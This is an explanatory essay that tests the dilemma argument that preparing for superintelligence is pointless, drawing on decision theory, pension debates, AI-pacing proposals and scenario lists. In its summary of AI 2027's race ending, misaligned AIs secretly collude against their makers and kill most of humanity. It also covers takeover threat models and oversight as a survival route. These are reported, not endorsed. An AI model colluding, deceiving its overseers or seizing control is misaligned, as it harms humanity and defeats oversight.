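# Is preparing for superintelligence pointless? How to test the argument that only two outcomes are possible

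## What the argument claims and what it would rule out

According to the dilemma argument, governments, researchers and households that prepare now for superintelligence are wasting their time. Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People who make the argument reason that a superintelligence will either solve humanity's problems or destroy humanity. If it solves them, it will fix whatever people were preparing for, and if it destroys humanity, nobody will be left to benefit from the preparation. Forum users apply this reasoning to their pensions, and researchers have set out a more careful version in order to answer it.

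### Superintelligence, alignment and preparation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in 2006 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with other people. The definition doesn't specify what the intellect runs on or whether it is conscious. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter sceptical of the grander promises about such systems, treats this definition as the standard one.

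Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses the term for AI that performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A superintelligence would far outperform even the best professionals, and people might live with AGI for some time before superintelligence is developed.

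A system is aligned if it reliably pursues the aims its makers meant it to have. People also use the word alignment for the work of making systems aligned. A system can be highly capable without having the aims its makers intended. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* retells Bostrom's best-known illustration, in which a superintelligence told to maximise paperclips uses up all the matter in the universe on them, because nobody also told it to leave people unharmed. A system may also faithfully serve makers whose own aims are bad, so an aligned superintelligence need not be benevolent, although the dilemma argument usually treats the two as the same.

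Preparation means anything people do before superintelligence to make its arrival, or the years before it, go better. Examples include alignment research, a treaty on who may claim resources in space, a rule that keeps one group from using AI to seize a government, a course that teaches civil servants to use AI, and monthly payments into a pension. These have little in common except their timing, which is one reason to be careful with an argument that they are all pointless.

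### The premises and the logic

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence will be either benevolent or catastrophic.
2. If it is benevolent, preparation is useless.
3. If it is catastrophic, preparation is useless.
4. So preparation is pointless.

Logicians call this form of argument a dilemma and its two cases horns. Here the good horn is a benevolent superintelligence and the bad horn is a catastrophic one. The form is valid, which means that if all the premises are true, the conclusion must be true too. Suppose that preparation does have a point. Then the superintelligence cannot be benevolent, because preparation would be useless under premise 2, and it cannot be catastrophic, because preparation would be useless under premise 3. This contradicts premise 1, under which it must be one or the other.

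A valid argument can still have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false. Because this argument is valid, a critic who thinks some preparation is worthwhile has to say which premise fails, not just complain that the conclusion is defeatist.

The two premises about uselessness are stronger than they seem, because the argument works only if "useless" means that things would have gone just as well without the preparation. Someone might agree that earlier preparations would have no further use once a benevolent superintelligence existed, and still believe that those preparations were the reason it turned out benevolent. On that view, premise 2 is false, however many problems the superintelligence solves.

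### Three versions of the argument

How much the argument rules out depends on what its user means by "preparation". The fatalist version rules out all preparation, including alignment research. The alignment-only version rules out everything except alignment research. The private version is about what individuals do for themselves, such as saving for old age or training for a career.

Fatalism is more a mood than a position that people defend in print. In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, a September 2026 essay for the magazine *Prospect*, Mudd writes of "the current AI fatalism". But the best-known pessimists are not fatalists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned about superintelligence for many years, comes close to predicting the bad outcome outright. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI says its research scientists expect "an unprecedented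 catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. This forecast depends on someone building such AI, which MIRI works to prevent.

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, is a good test case because he accepts something like the private version of the argument but rejects the fatalist one. *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Soares puts the chance of extinction from AI within ten years above 50% and has not paid into his retirement account for a decade. In the same interview, he said "I don't think it's inevitable" and described doing everything he can to prevent it. The headline describes him as "so sure" of death, which is much stronger than a probability above 50%. His positions are consistent because his savings cannot affect whether the catastrophe happens, while he thinks his work might.

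The alignment-only version is the most carefully stated. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it is common for people who expect superintelligence to think that outcomes are "effectively all-or-nothing" and depend on alignment alone. Later in the paper they give the full argument, covering both outcomes, as a sceptic's reply to their own list of challenges (new weapons, seizures of power by small groups, the rights of digital minds). The sceptic argues that if superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it takes over and the other challenges no longer matter, and if it is aligned, people can use it to meet them. The sceptic concludes that the only thing to prepare for now is alignment.

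MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this, mainly because some challenges arrive, and some chances to meet them disappear, before a superintelligence could help. But they concede a fair amount to the sceptic. For example, if AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, paying people to search for drug candidates by hand has limited value, because the later work will far exceed theirs.

They suggest that the all-or-nothing view is common and cite two works in a footnote, but one of them is an odd fit. *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* (Barnes, 2021) lists reasons why a future without extinction might be utopian or dystopian, and how AI might push it either way. A dystopia that people survive is not one of the two cases in the dilemma. Better evidence comes from LessWrong, an internet forum where people have argued about AI risk for well over a decade.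 A commenter on *The other side of the tidal wave* wrote that without an aligned-AI utopia people almost certainly die, and that "there aren't really attractors in-between those two". An attractor is a state towards which many different paths lead, so the commenter is claiming that a future that starts in the middle will not stay there. A LessWrong post, *The apocalypse is near*, says more tentatively that extreme scenarios "seem more likely" than a variation on today's world.

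Lovre's essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* plots this way of thinking as a probability distribution over how much of its possible value the future achieves. In what Lovre calls the standard, extremely simplified LessWrong story, everyone dies if nobody has solved alignment when a very powerful AI appears, and something like utopia follows if somebody has. The resulting distribution is bimodal, with one sharp peak near 0%, another near 100%, and almost nothing between them. People who think this way tend to sum up their forecasts in two numbers, the probability of the bad peak, or "p(doom)", and the time left until the AI arrives. Lovre notes that no particular thinker need hold the story in this form, because it is what remains after the ideas have spread from person to person.

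A little arithmetic shows what the picture implies for action. The expected value of a choice is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability. Let *p* be the probability of doom, and give doom the value 0 and utopia the value 1. The expected value of the future is then

*p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 − *p*.

Only *p* is left in the formula, so the only way to improve the future is to lower it. This is the alignment-only version of the argument, and the two-peaked forecast supports it rather well. The formula does not support fatalism, which also requires the claim that nobody can change *p*. Lowering *p* from 50% to 49% would add a hundredth of everything the future could be worth.

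Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance of a middling future, with an average value of 0.4. Raising that average to 0.5 adds 0.02 to the expected value, as much as moving two percentage points of probability from doom to utopia. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that if middling futures are reasonably likely, work on improving them can compete with work on alignment.

Lovre's own curve has a great deal in the middle. The essay gives four reasons, in what it describes as a "quick and dirty list":

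- AI will probably gain power gradually, so that weaker systems will already have changed the world, and on balance made it more resilient, before any system could disempower humanity for good.
- Abilities are uneven, and there may be superhuman AI mathematicians that are not superhuman at much else.
- Alignment may be fairly easy, while humanity is rather unlikely to use it for the most ambitious moral projects.
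- People may find it easier to trade with AI systems than pessimists suppose.

Together, these points lead Lovre to expect a future more like the present, a compromise among many parties. The essay offers no data for any of them, and someone who defends the two-peaked forecast could dispute each one. But it is useful for showing how much our priorities depend on the forecast we accept. Lovre's priorities are AI advisers that do not flatter their users, AI work that is varied and beautiful as well as correct, and much more concern for the welfare of AI systems. Hardly any of this would make sense as a priority under the two-peaked forecast.

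### The argument applied to pensions

The private version of the argument is the one people act on. In *Rational retirement plans*, a LessWrong user called ik advises people between their twenties and forties to plan only for the next 20 years, because superintelligence will probably arrive within that time. In ik's view, savings will be wasted if it brings doom and unnecessary if it is aligned, since a tiny income, perhaps a dollar a month, will then buy everything a person could want. A commenter on *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* likewise suggests that money may be worth nothing after AGI, "either because we're dead or because the world moved on". Elon Musk relied only on the good outcome when he called retirement saving irrelevant because of coming abundance (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*).

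Some people who work on alignment seem to agree. In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, tobyj recalls an alignment researcher saying at a party in 2022 that no colleague took more than the minimum pension. This is one remark, retold from memory, and several people replied to the post that they still pay into their pensions. Annapurna (2026) raised the question again on LessWrong in November, in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, and one of the first replies was that a person who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years "still need[s] a plan for the other 20%".

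That reply disputes premise 1. The two outcomes might account for most of the probability and still leave some chance that superintelligence comes late or never, and that people grow old in the usual way. *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes estimating the chance that AI will not have transformed the world by the time you retire, and saving that percentage of what you would otherwise have saved. If you put the chance at 20%, you would save a fifth of the usual amount.

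A simple model suggests that this rough rule may be too low. Suppose a person divides a fixed sum between spending now and spending in retirement, and each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. If an ordinary retirement is certain, the best choice is to save half. If an ordinary retirement has a 20% chance and savings are worthless otherwise, the best choice is to save one sixth, a third of the usual amount. Strong belief in the dilemma therefore greatly reduces the sensible level of saving, but only certainty reduces it to zero.

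Others who answered ik disputed the premises that preparation is useless. One pointed out that savings can pay for several years of alignment work before any superintelligence exists, so preparing for oneself can end up helping the public. Another doubted that money loses its value when each dollar buys more, since its owner can spend it on other people.

### Why the view appeals

The good horn and the bad horn both rest on the plausible premise that a superintelligence would be extremely powerful. MIRI describes the AI companies' stated goal as AI "general enough to do anything a human can do", from theoretical physics to social life. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the all-or-nothing view, but they still expect AI that can stand in for human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, with much longer healthy lives and enormous wealth among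 the possible results. A system well beyond that level could plausibly end most of the problems that people now work on or, if it had other aims, kill everyone. Human plans and institutions seem like very small obstacles to such a system, and the outcome seems to depend entirely on what it is trying to do.

Pessimists and optimists agree on this more than one might expect. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would think it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They object to building such minds before anyone knows how to align them.

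People also find some outcomes easier to picture than others. Mudd observes that those who are speeding AI up imagine its rewards in detail (cured diseases, the end of work, an escape from Earth), while the catastrophe stays abstract, a matter of probabilities and alignment failures that nobody has lived through. Fewer people depict a future of half-solved problems and muddled institutions than depict either extreme. Even the good outcome is vaguer than it looks. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* finds "very little by way of explanation" of how superhuman abilities would resolve problems such as poverty or global warming, where knowing what to do is only part of the difficulty.

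A superintelligence's power implies that its effects would be large, but not that they must take one of two forms. To reach that conclusion, a defender of the argument must also hold that the system's aims will be wholly right or wholly wrong, that little of importance will happen on the way to either outcome, and that a good outcome will be good for everybody. Some of these claims may be true and others false, so it is useful to assess each one separately.

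### The checks to run

1. Does preparation change which outcome comes about? If it does, both premises about uselessness are in trouble, because they assume that the outcome would have come anyway.
2. Are there only two outcomes? This tests premise 1 directly.
3. Can a superintelligence be partly aligned? This tests premise 1 again, by way of the system's aims.
4. Does every future end up either near the best or near worthless? A defender can use this claim, which philosophers have named Dichotomy, to rescue premise 1 even if the futures themselves are very varied.
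5. How long does the transition last, from AI that can replace human researchers to superintelligence and whatever settlement follows? A long one gives preparation time to pay off before either horn arrives, which counts against premises 2 and 3.
6. Which problems can wait for an aligned superintelligence? Any that cannot wait are exceptions to premise 2.
7. Who shares in the good outcome? Premise 2 is much less convincing for people who might be left out.

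## First check: does preparation change which outcome comes about?

### The lazy argument

Ancient philosophers knew an argument of the same form about illness. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other must be fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Cicero's *De Fato* (translated in 1942) reports that philosophers called this the idle argument, because anyone who obeyed it would never do anything. It is also known as the lazy argument.

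Cicero adds that the argument can be made without mentioning fate, by saying that the statement "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity. Hardly anyone who thinks preparing for superintelligence is pointless believes in fate, but many reason that the future will turn out one way or the other and that nothing we do now can change which.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed that everything is fated but still wanted people to call doctors. To reconcile these views, he distinguished between two kinds of outcome. A simple outcome will happen whatever anyone does, and his example was that Socrates will die on a certain day. Other outcomes are fated together with the acts that produce them. Milo may be fated to wrestle at Olympia, for example, but he can't wrestle without an opponent. In the same way, a patient's recovery may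 be fated only together with the doctor's visit.

Carneades, a later sceptic, was not satisfied with this. He argued that if earlier causes settle everything, nothing is in our power, including whether we call the doctor. Philosophers still disagree about free will, but the lazy argument fails whoever is right, because treatment can cure someone even if their decision to seek it was settled long ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* explains that "if I don't seek treatment, I will die" can be true even of such a person.

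It remains a question of fact whether the outcome of superintelligence is simple, like the death of Socrates, or depends on what people do beforehand. Fatalists need it to be simple, but that doesn't follow from the claim that the outcome will be either good or bad. The same claim is true of the patient's illness, whose outcome can depend on treatment.

### Air raids and exams

The argument came back during the Second World War. The philosopher Michael Dummett recalls in *Bringing About the Past* (1964) that it was very popular in London during the bombing. People reasoned that either a bomb was going to kill you or it wasn't. If it was, your precautions would fail, and if it wasn't, you didn't need them, so going to the shelter was pointless. They even applied this to particular bombs, saying that each one either "had my number on it" or did not.

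Dummett accepts that statements about the future are already true or false, which Aristotle is usually thought to have denied in order to escape fatalism. He also allows the fatalist's step from "you will survive" to "if you take no precautions, you will survive". This step is valid on a weak reading of "if", familiar from logic textbooks, in which a conditional is true whenever its second half is true. But on that reading a conditional is also true whenever its first half is false, so "if you take no precautions, you will be killed" may also be true of a person who goes to the shelter. Both conditionals can be true of someone who survived because of the shelter, so the fatalist's conditional can't show that the precautions were useless.

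The fatalist in the air raid starts from a premise that nobody can dispute, since a bomb will either kill you or not. The claim that a superintelligence will be either benevolent or catastrophic is much easier to doubt. But even if someone proved it, preparing wouldn't necessarily be pointless, because it could still affect which outcome occurs, just as taking shelter could affect whether a Londoner survived the raid.

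Forecasts can mislead in a similar way. An optimist who gives the good outcome a 90% chance presumably expects companies to keep testing their systems and researchers to keep working on alignment. If they stopped because of the forecast, it would no longer apply.

Decision theorists like to illustrate the same mistake with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if she is going to pass an exam, and also if she is going to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with this case and explains that her reasoning goes wrong because studying raises the probability of passing.

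*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, adds numbers to the student's choice. Passing is worth 5 to her if she had fun instead of studying and 1 if she studied. Failing is worth −2 if she had fun and −8 if she studied. Whether she passes or fails, she is better off not having studied. But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Weighted by those probabilities, studying is worth 0.1 and not studying is worth −0.6, so she should study.

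### When dominance is safe

The student relied on dominance, the rule that one act is better than another if it does better in every possible state of the world. The rule is attractive because you can use it without knowing how likely the states are. But Schmidtz and Wright say in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that before using it, we have to divide the possible states so that their probabilities don't depend on which act we choose. "Will pass" and "will fail" don't meet this condition, because studying changes how likely they are.

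Here is the dilemma about superintelligence in the same form, with invented numbers. The good outcome is worth 100, the bad outcome is worth 0, and preparing lowers the value of either by 1.

| | Superintelligence is benevolent | Superintelligence is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 99 | −1 |
| Do not prepare | 100 | 0 |

Not preparing wins in both columns. Now suppose that the chance of the good outcome is 50% without preparation and 53% with it. The expected values are:

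- Prepare: 0.53 × 99 + 0.47 × (−1) = 52
- Do not prepare: 0.50 × 100 + 0.50 × 0 = 50

Preparation is better by 2 overall, even though it is worse in each column. With these values, it is worth doing whenever it raises the chance of the good outcome by more than one percentage point.

The starting probability makes no difference to this result. Moving the chance of a good outcome from 5% to 8% is worth as much as moving it from 50% to 53%, so neither pessimism nor optimism alone supports fatalism. A pessimist may have reasons to think extra percentage points are harder to gain, but that is a claim about how much preparation can change the odds, and it needs its own evidence.

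A fair test of dominance uses columns that don't depend on whether people prepare. Some futures will go well either way, some will go badly either way, and some will go well only if people prepare.

| | Good either way | Bad either way | Good only with preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Prepare | 99 | −1 | 99 |
| Do not prepare | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The expected values are still 52 and 50, but now neither act dominates. In effect, the fatalist has left out the last column. To justify leaving it out, they would have to show that the column's probability is zero or too small to make preparing worthwhile.

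A fair table would also have a column for futures that preparation ruins. Preparation could plausibly do such harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that a careful company can pull its rivals towards better practices, especially when it leads, but he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If preparation had a 3% chance of rescuing the future and a 2% chance of ruining it, the net gain would be one percentage point, which in this example would be just enough to justify preparing.

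Decision theorists disagree about what kind of independence dominance requires. Causal decision theorists require that the act not influence the state, while evidential decision theorists require that the act not be evidence about the state. These requirements give different answers in cases such as Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has guessed what you will choose and, based on that guess, has already put money in a box or left it empty. Your choice is evidence about the money but has no effect on it. Safety testing, if it works, makes the good outcome more likely and is also evidence that the good outcome is coming, so dominance can't be used to argue against it under either theory.

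The rule does work against some preparations. Pension payments don't affect which outcome comes about, so the condition holds for them. Anyone defending them has to dispute the premises, as the LessWrong commenters did.

### How much influence does one actor have?

None of this proves that preparation affects the outcome, but Amodei argues that it does. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He says that whether people lose control of a system depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. He has an interest in this view, because it makes building such systems look more defensible. But people who want his company to stop also think that human choices matter, above all the choice of whether to build superintelligence.

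A fatalist can accept all this and make a stronger argument, that perhaps humanity as a whole can change the outcome but no single person or company can. Anthropic recently provided something close to a test of this. In November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The main reasons, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said Anthropic would postpone the training further if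 needed.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that dangerous capabilities arrive a median of two to three days later in the model. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed.

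This is good evidence for the fatalist's fallback position. Anthropic, one of the most powerful companies in the field, made what it regards as a large sacrifice, and the dangerous period moved by less than a week. Some readers doubted that it was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway.

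But the estimate of two to three days covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how much safer they will be. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model weights much harder to steal, or to find a serious flaw in its alignment methods, the benefit could be considerable even if the date didn't move. The benefit could also be zero, and the modelling doesn't settle which because it leaves out what the company does with the time.

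#### Small chances and large stakes

Even a tiny influence can be worth having when the stakes are large enough. Suppose a researcher's career lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred million. With about eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 80 lives, not counting people born later. The probability is invented, but few careers save that many lives. In the first table, preparation used up a hundredth of what was at stake, so it had to improve the odds by a whole percentage point to be worthwhile. One person's career is a much smaller fraction of what everyone stands to lose, so a much smaller improvement would justify it.

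There are two reasons to be careful with this arithmetic. First, nobody can measure an influence of one in a hundred million, or even be sure that it is positive, and multiplying a made-up tiny number by an enormous one can justify almost anything. How to choose without trustworthy probabilities is a separate problem. Second, the calculation works only for people who care about others. If you count only your own life, a one-in-a-hundred-million improvement in your chance of survival is worth very little effort, so the fatalist is more or less right that preparing is pointless for you.

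#### Acting together

Many actors can together have a substantial influence on the outcome even if each has almost none. If a thousand organisations each added a hundredth of a percentage point to the chance of the good outcome, and their effects simply added up, the total would be ten percentage points.

Some actions have little effect, or even a harmful one, unless others join in. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines a company that thinks there is about an 80% chance of things going well if it leads the race and only 60% if a rival does. By those estimates, the company would make things worse by stopping alone. The percentages are a forum user's illustration, and they are flattering to Anthropic, whose position the comment defends. But if they are right, one company's choice to drop out lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points, which counts against fatalism.

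*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes the same difficulty, saying that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down together. Building those tools is a form of preparation, and its value depends on how many companies and countries eventually use them.

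The available estimates suggest that a common rule could do more than Anthropic's delay, though perhaps less than one might hope. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence itself by about four months. During the wait, researchers can keep using the best model already available, which is only slightly worse.

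The number of companies taking part explains only part of the difference between days and months. The waiting period also recurs with each new model, and it restricts research, which Anthropic's delay did not. But a law can repeatedly slow every competitor without giving any of them the lead, and a company acting alone can't do that.

Gould and Bostock still find four months disappointing compared with the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slowing down so that work on the risks could keep up. Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. Having seen the details, he thinks 85 would have been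 fairer, and he wants AI development to stop.

### Delaying superintelligence, or not building it

Häggström's demand points to an option that the dilemma leaves out, which is to build superintelligence later, when people understand it better, or never to build it. The statement "A superintelligence will be either benevolent or catastrophic" assumes that there will be a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence eventually. They think the choice is between rushing, which they expect to kill everyone, and taking the time to do the job properly, rather than between "now" and "never". Some people object that delay would also lead to deaths, because a superintelligence could cure diseases that people are dying of now. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that medical research can continue without superintelligence, with help from narrower AI, and that a rogue superintelligence would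 kill the same patients.

That answer depends on their forecast. If rushing ahead were nearly certain to kill everyone, the patients would lose almost nothing by waiting, but if the risk were 5%, the cures they missed would matter much more. In the units of the tables above, a delay that raises the chance of the good outcome from 50% to 60% is worth 10, so it is worthwhile unless the deaths and lost benefits during the wait exceed a tenth of the difference between the best outcome and the worst.

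People also disagree about whether a long delay is achievable. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes it can be built safely. Lifland and the AI Futures Project think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. They want AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments try hard to negotiate one. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland and the AI Futures Project would want development to resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

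People often end these discussions by saying "Someone will build it anyway." This is another claim that an outcome is simple in Chrysippus's sense, meaning that it will happen whatever anyone does. It might be true, and competition between companies and between states is a better reason to believe it than anything in the original dilemma. But its truth depends partly on whether governments can agree to slow down and check that others are doing the same, and people can work on both.

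### If control is impossible

Some people who expect the bad outcome object that nobody has shown superintelligence can be controlled or aligned, even in principle. If it can't be, research on aligning it won't change the outcome.

Control may be possible even if nobody has proved it, and a small chance of that may be enough to justify the work. Suppose you are 90% sure that nobody can control a superintelligence. Suppose also that, if control is possible, a serious research effort would raise the chance of achieving it from 30% to 60%. The effort then adds 0.1 × 30 = 3 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, the same as preparation added in the first table.

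If control is instead impossible, alignment research would be largely wasted, and it might do harm by giving people false confidence. But preventing anyone from building a superintelligence would become more important, which is why people who make this objection often call for a global moratorium. Amodei, who thinks safe development is possible, writes that his company would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

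The bad outcome is simple only if nobody can control a superintelligence and nobody can prevent one from being built. A person who is 80% sure of each claim, and treats them as independent, should be 64% sure of both.

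## Second check: are there only two outcomes?

Premise 1 leaves out the possibility that nobody ever builds a superintelligence, and it may leave out others. Anyone who relies on the premise has to show that its two outcomes are the only possible ones, or at least that any others are too unlikely to matter.

### How to test a list of outcomes

The easiest way to make a list of outcomes complete is to pair one outcome with its opposite, such as "humanity suffers a catastrophe" and "it doesn't". But "no catastrophe" covers paradise, a slightly richer version of today's world and a dictatorship that collapses after fifty years, and hardly anyone would claim that preparation is useless in all three. This pairing therefore makes premise 1 true but premise 2 implausible. To keep premise 2 plausible, a defender has to define the good outcome much more narrowly, as a world in which a superintelligence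 solves nearly all our problems, and then the two outcomes may not cover every possible future.

A systematic way to look for gaps is to name the things that could vary and then combine them. For superintelligence, four seem especially important:

- whether and when it comes (soon, after several decades, or never)
- how many such systems there are (one or several)
- whom they obey (the public at large, a few people, or nobody)
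- what humans keep (good lives and influence over the future, good lives only, or neither)

If superintelligence comes, these give 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. If it never comes, only the last item applies, which adds three. The good horn accounts for four of the 39 and the bad horn for another four. The other 31 are not equally likely, and a few make little sense, such as systems that obey the public and leave it with nothing. Anyone could also inflate the count by slicing the categories more finely. But the exercise turns up futures that are easy to overlook, and a defender needs a reason to rule each of them out. These are the main ones:

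| Outcome | Why it fits neither horn | What preparation could affect |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence for decades | Nothing arrives that could solve or end everything | Jobs, schools, pensions, misuse of weaker AI |
| Several rival systems | No single system decides what happens | Agreements between the systems' owners |
| Humans alive but without influence | People may live well, but they no longer steer events | Laws that keep humans in important decisions |
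| Rule by a few people | The systems are obedient, but only to their rulers | Limits on who may control the systems |
| A severe setback, then recovery | Many people die, and the survivors rebuild | Food, medicine and knowledge for the survivors |

Systems that are aligned in some respects and not in others could lead to several of these.

### Five worlds and four ways to survive

In 2023, the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak made an early attempt at a longer list in *Five Worlds of AI*. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls. In Futurama, AI is as important as the industrial revolution, but people still use it as a tool, mostly for good. AI-Dystopia has the same technology, but with mass surveillance, widespread unemployment and a tiny rich elite. In Singularia, self-improving AI systems act like benevolent gods toward humans, and in Paperclipalypse such systems kill everyone.

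The dilemma contains only Singularia and Paperclipalypse. Aaronson and Barak admit that even their list of five worlds is incomplete. They chose extreme cases and expect that the real future could mix these worlds or move from one to another. They also point out that people might disagree about whether the same future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia, much as they disagree about the world today. One reader suggested adding a fast-changing future with such a mix of good and bad that its overall value is a matter of opinion.

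The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other side and ask how humanity could avoid destruction. They find four main ways:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and nobody manages to build extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans it.
- Alignment: people build it, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
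- Oversight: people build it with dangerous goals, but can reliably detect and disable it.

To estimate the chance of doom, they multiply the chances that each of these fails, given that the ones before it have failed. Their imaginary "alignment fan" gives the four a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of success, so the chance of doom is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%.

On the same figures, the other 78.4% consists of a 10% chance of a technical plateau, 18% of a ban, 36% of alignment and 14.4% of oversight. So even someone with high hopes for alignment gives a 28% chance to futures without extremely powerful AI. The percentages are made up, but they show how much a single figure for p(doom) leaves out.

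Not all of the 36% would count as the good outcome either. Alignment in this scheme requires only that AI systems don't want to destroy humanity. They might care only about mathematics, or leave Earth to explore space. They might also seize the planet and keep humans in something like a wildlife refuge, although Cappelen and colleagues concede that this may not fully count as survival. A world in which AI systems govern but leave people free in their private lives counts as survival.

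### No superintelligence for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a future in which neither outcome happens in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world as electricity did, profoundly but over decades. They argue that after researchers invent a method, companies still have to turn it into products, people have to adopt those products, and organisations have to change how they work. These later stages depend on habits, laws and safety rules, so they may be slow even if the research is fast. They also expect people to stay in control of highly capable systems by fairly ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

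Recent progress is evidence against AI-Fizzle. When the AI Futures Project checked its 2025 scenario against events in mid-2026, it found that AI was advancing about 70–90% as fast as the scenario had predicted. This is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who could accept rapid progress in the laboratory and still expect hospitals and courts to change slowly. Their view is much less plausible if AI systems can take over the research and also build the robots and factories, because fewer of the slow human stages would then remain.

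*Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), considers futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. These scenarios cover what AI could do by 2030, so they are relevant to whether superintelligence comes soon, but not to how it would treat us. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its own scenarios for advanced AI by combining a systematic method with its staff's judgement and feedback from independent experts. A procedure like this makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient future, but people still have to decide which futures are worth writing up.

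### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, appears to support the dilemma because it has two endings. The scenario follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as it automates its own research. In late 2027, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their best system is working against them, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to carry on.

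In the race ending, they carry on. The American AI and its Chinese rival, neither of which shares its makers' aims, secretly make a deal and design a common successor. For a while, life seems wonderful, with cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. Then, in mid-2030, the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because humans take up space it wants for factories and solar panels.

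In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to pause and reassess. Researchers shut down the suspect system and eventually build a superintelligence aligned to the committee. This gives a handful of people power over all humanity, and the future is bright because they happen to use it fairly well. They also have to bargain with a misaligned Chinese superintelligence, which gets resources in deep space in return for its cooperation.

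This outcome combines two of those in the table, rival systems and rule by a few people, so it is hardly the good outcome in the argument. The AI Futures Project describes it as largely good for the world, but *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as "an irreversible concentration of power". Both descriptions fit, because how well it turns out depends on what the committee and its successors choose to do.

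The number of endings is also weak evidence of how many futures are possible. The AI Futures Project first wrote the race ending, which its members found most plausible, and then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. The group explored many other branches and invited readers to write their own. In one of its later scenarios, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind.

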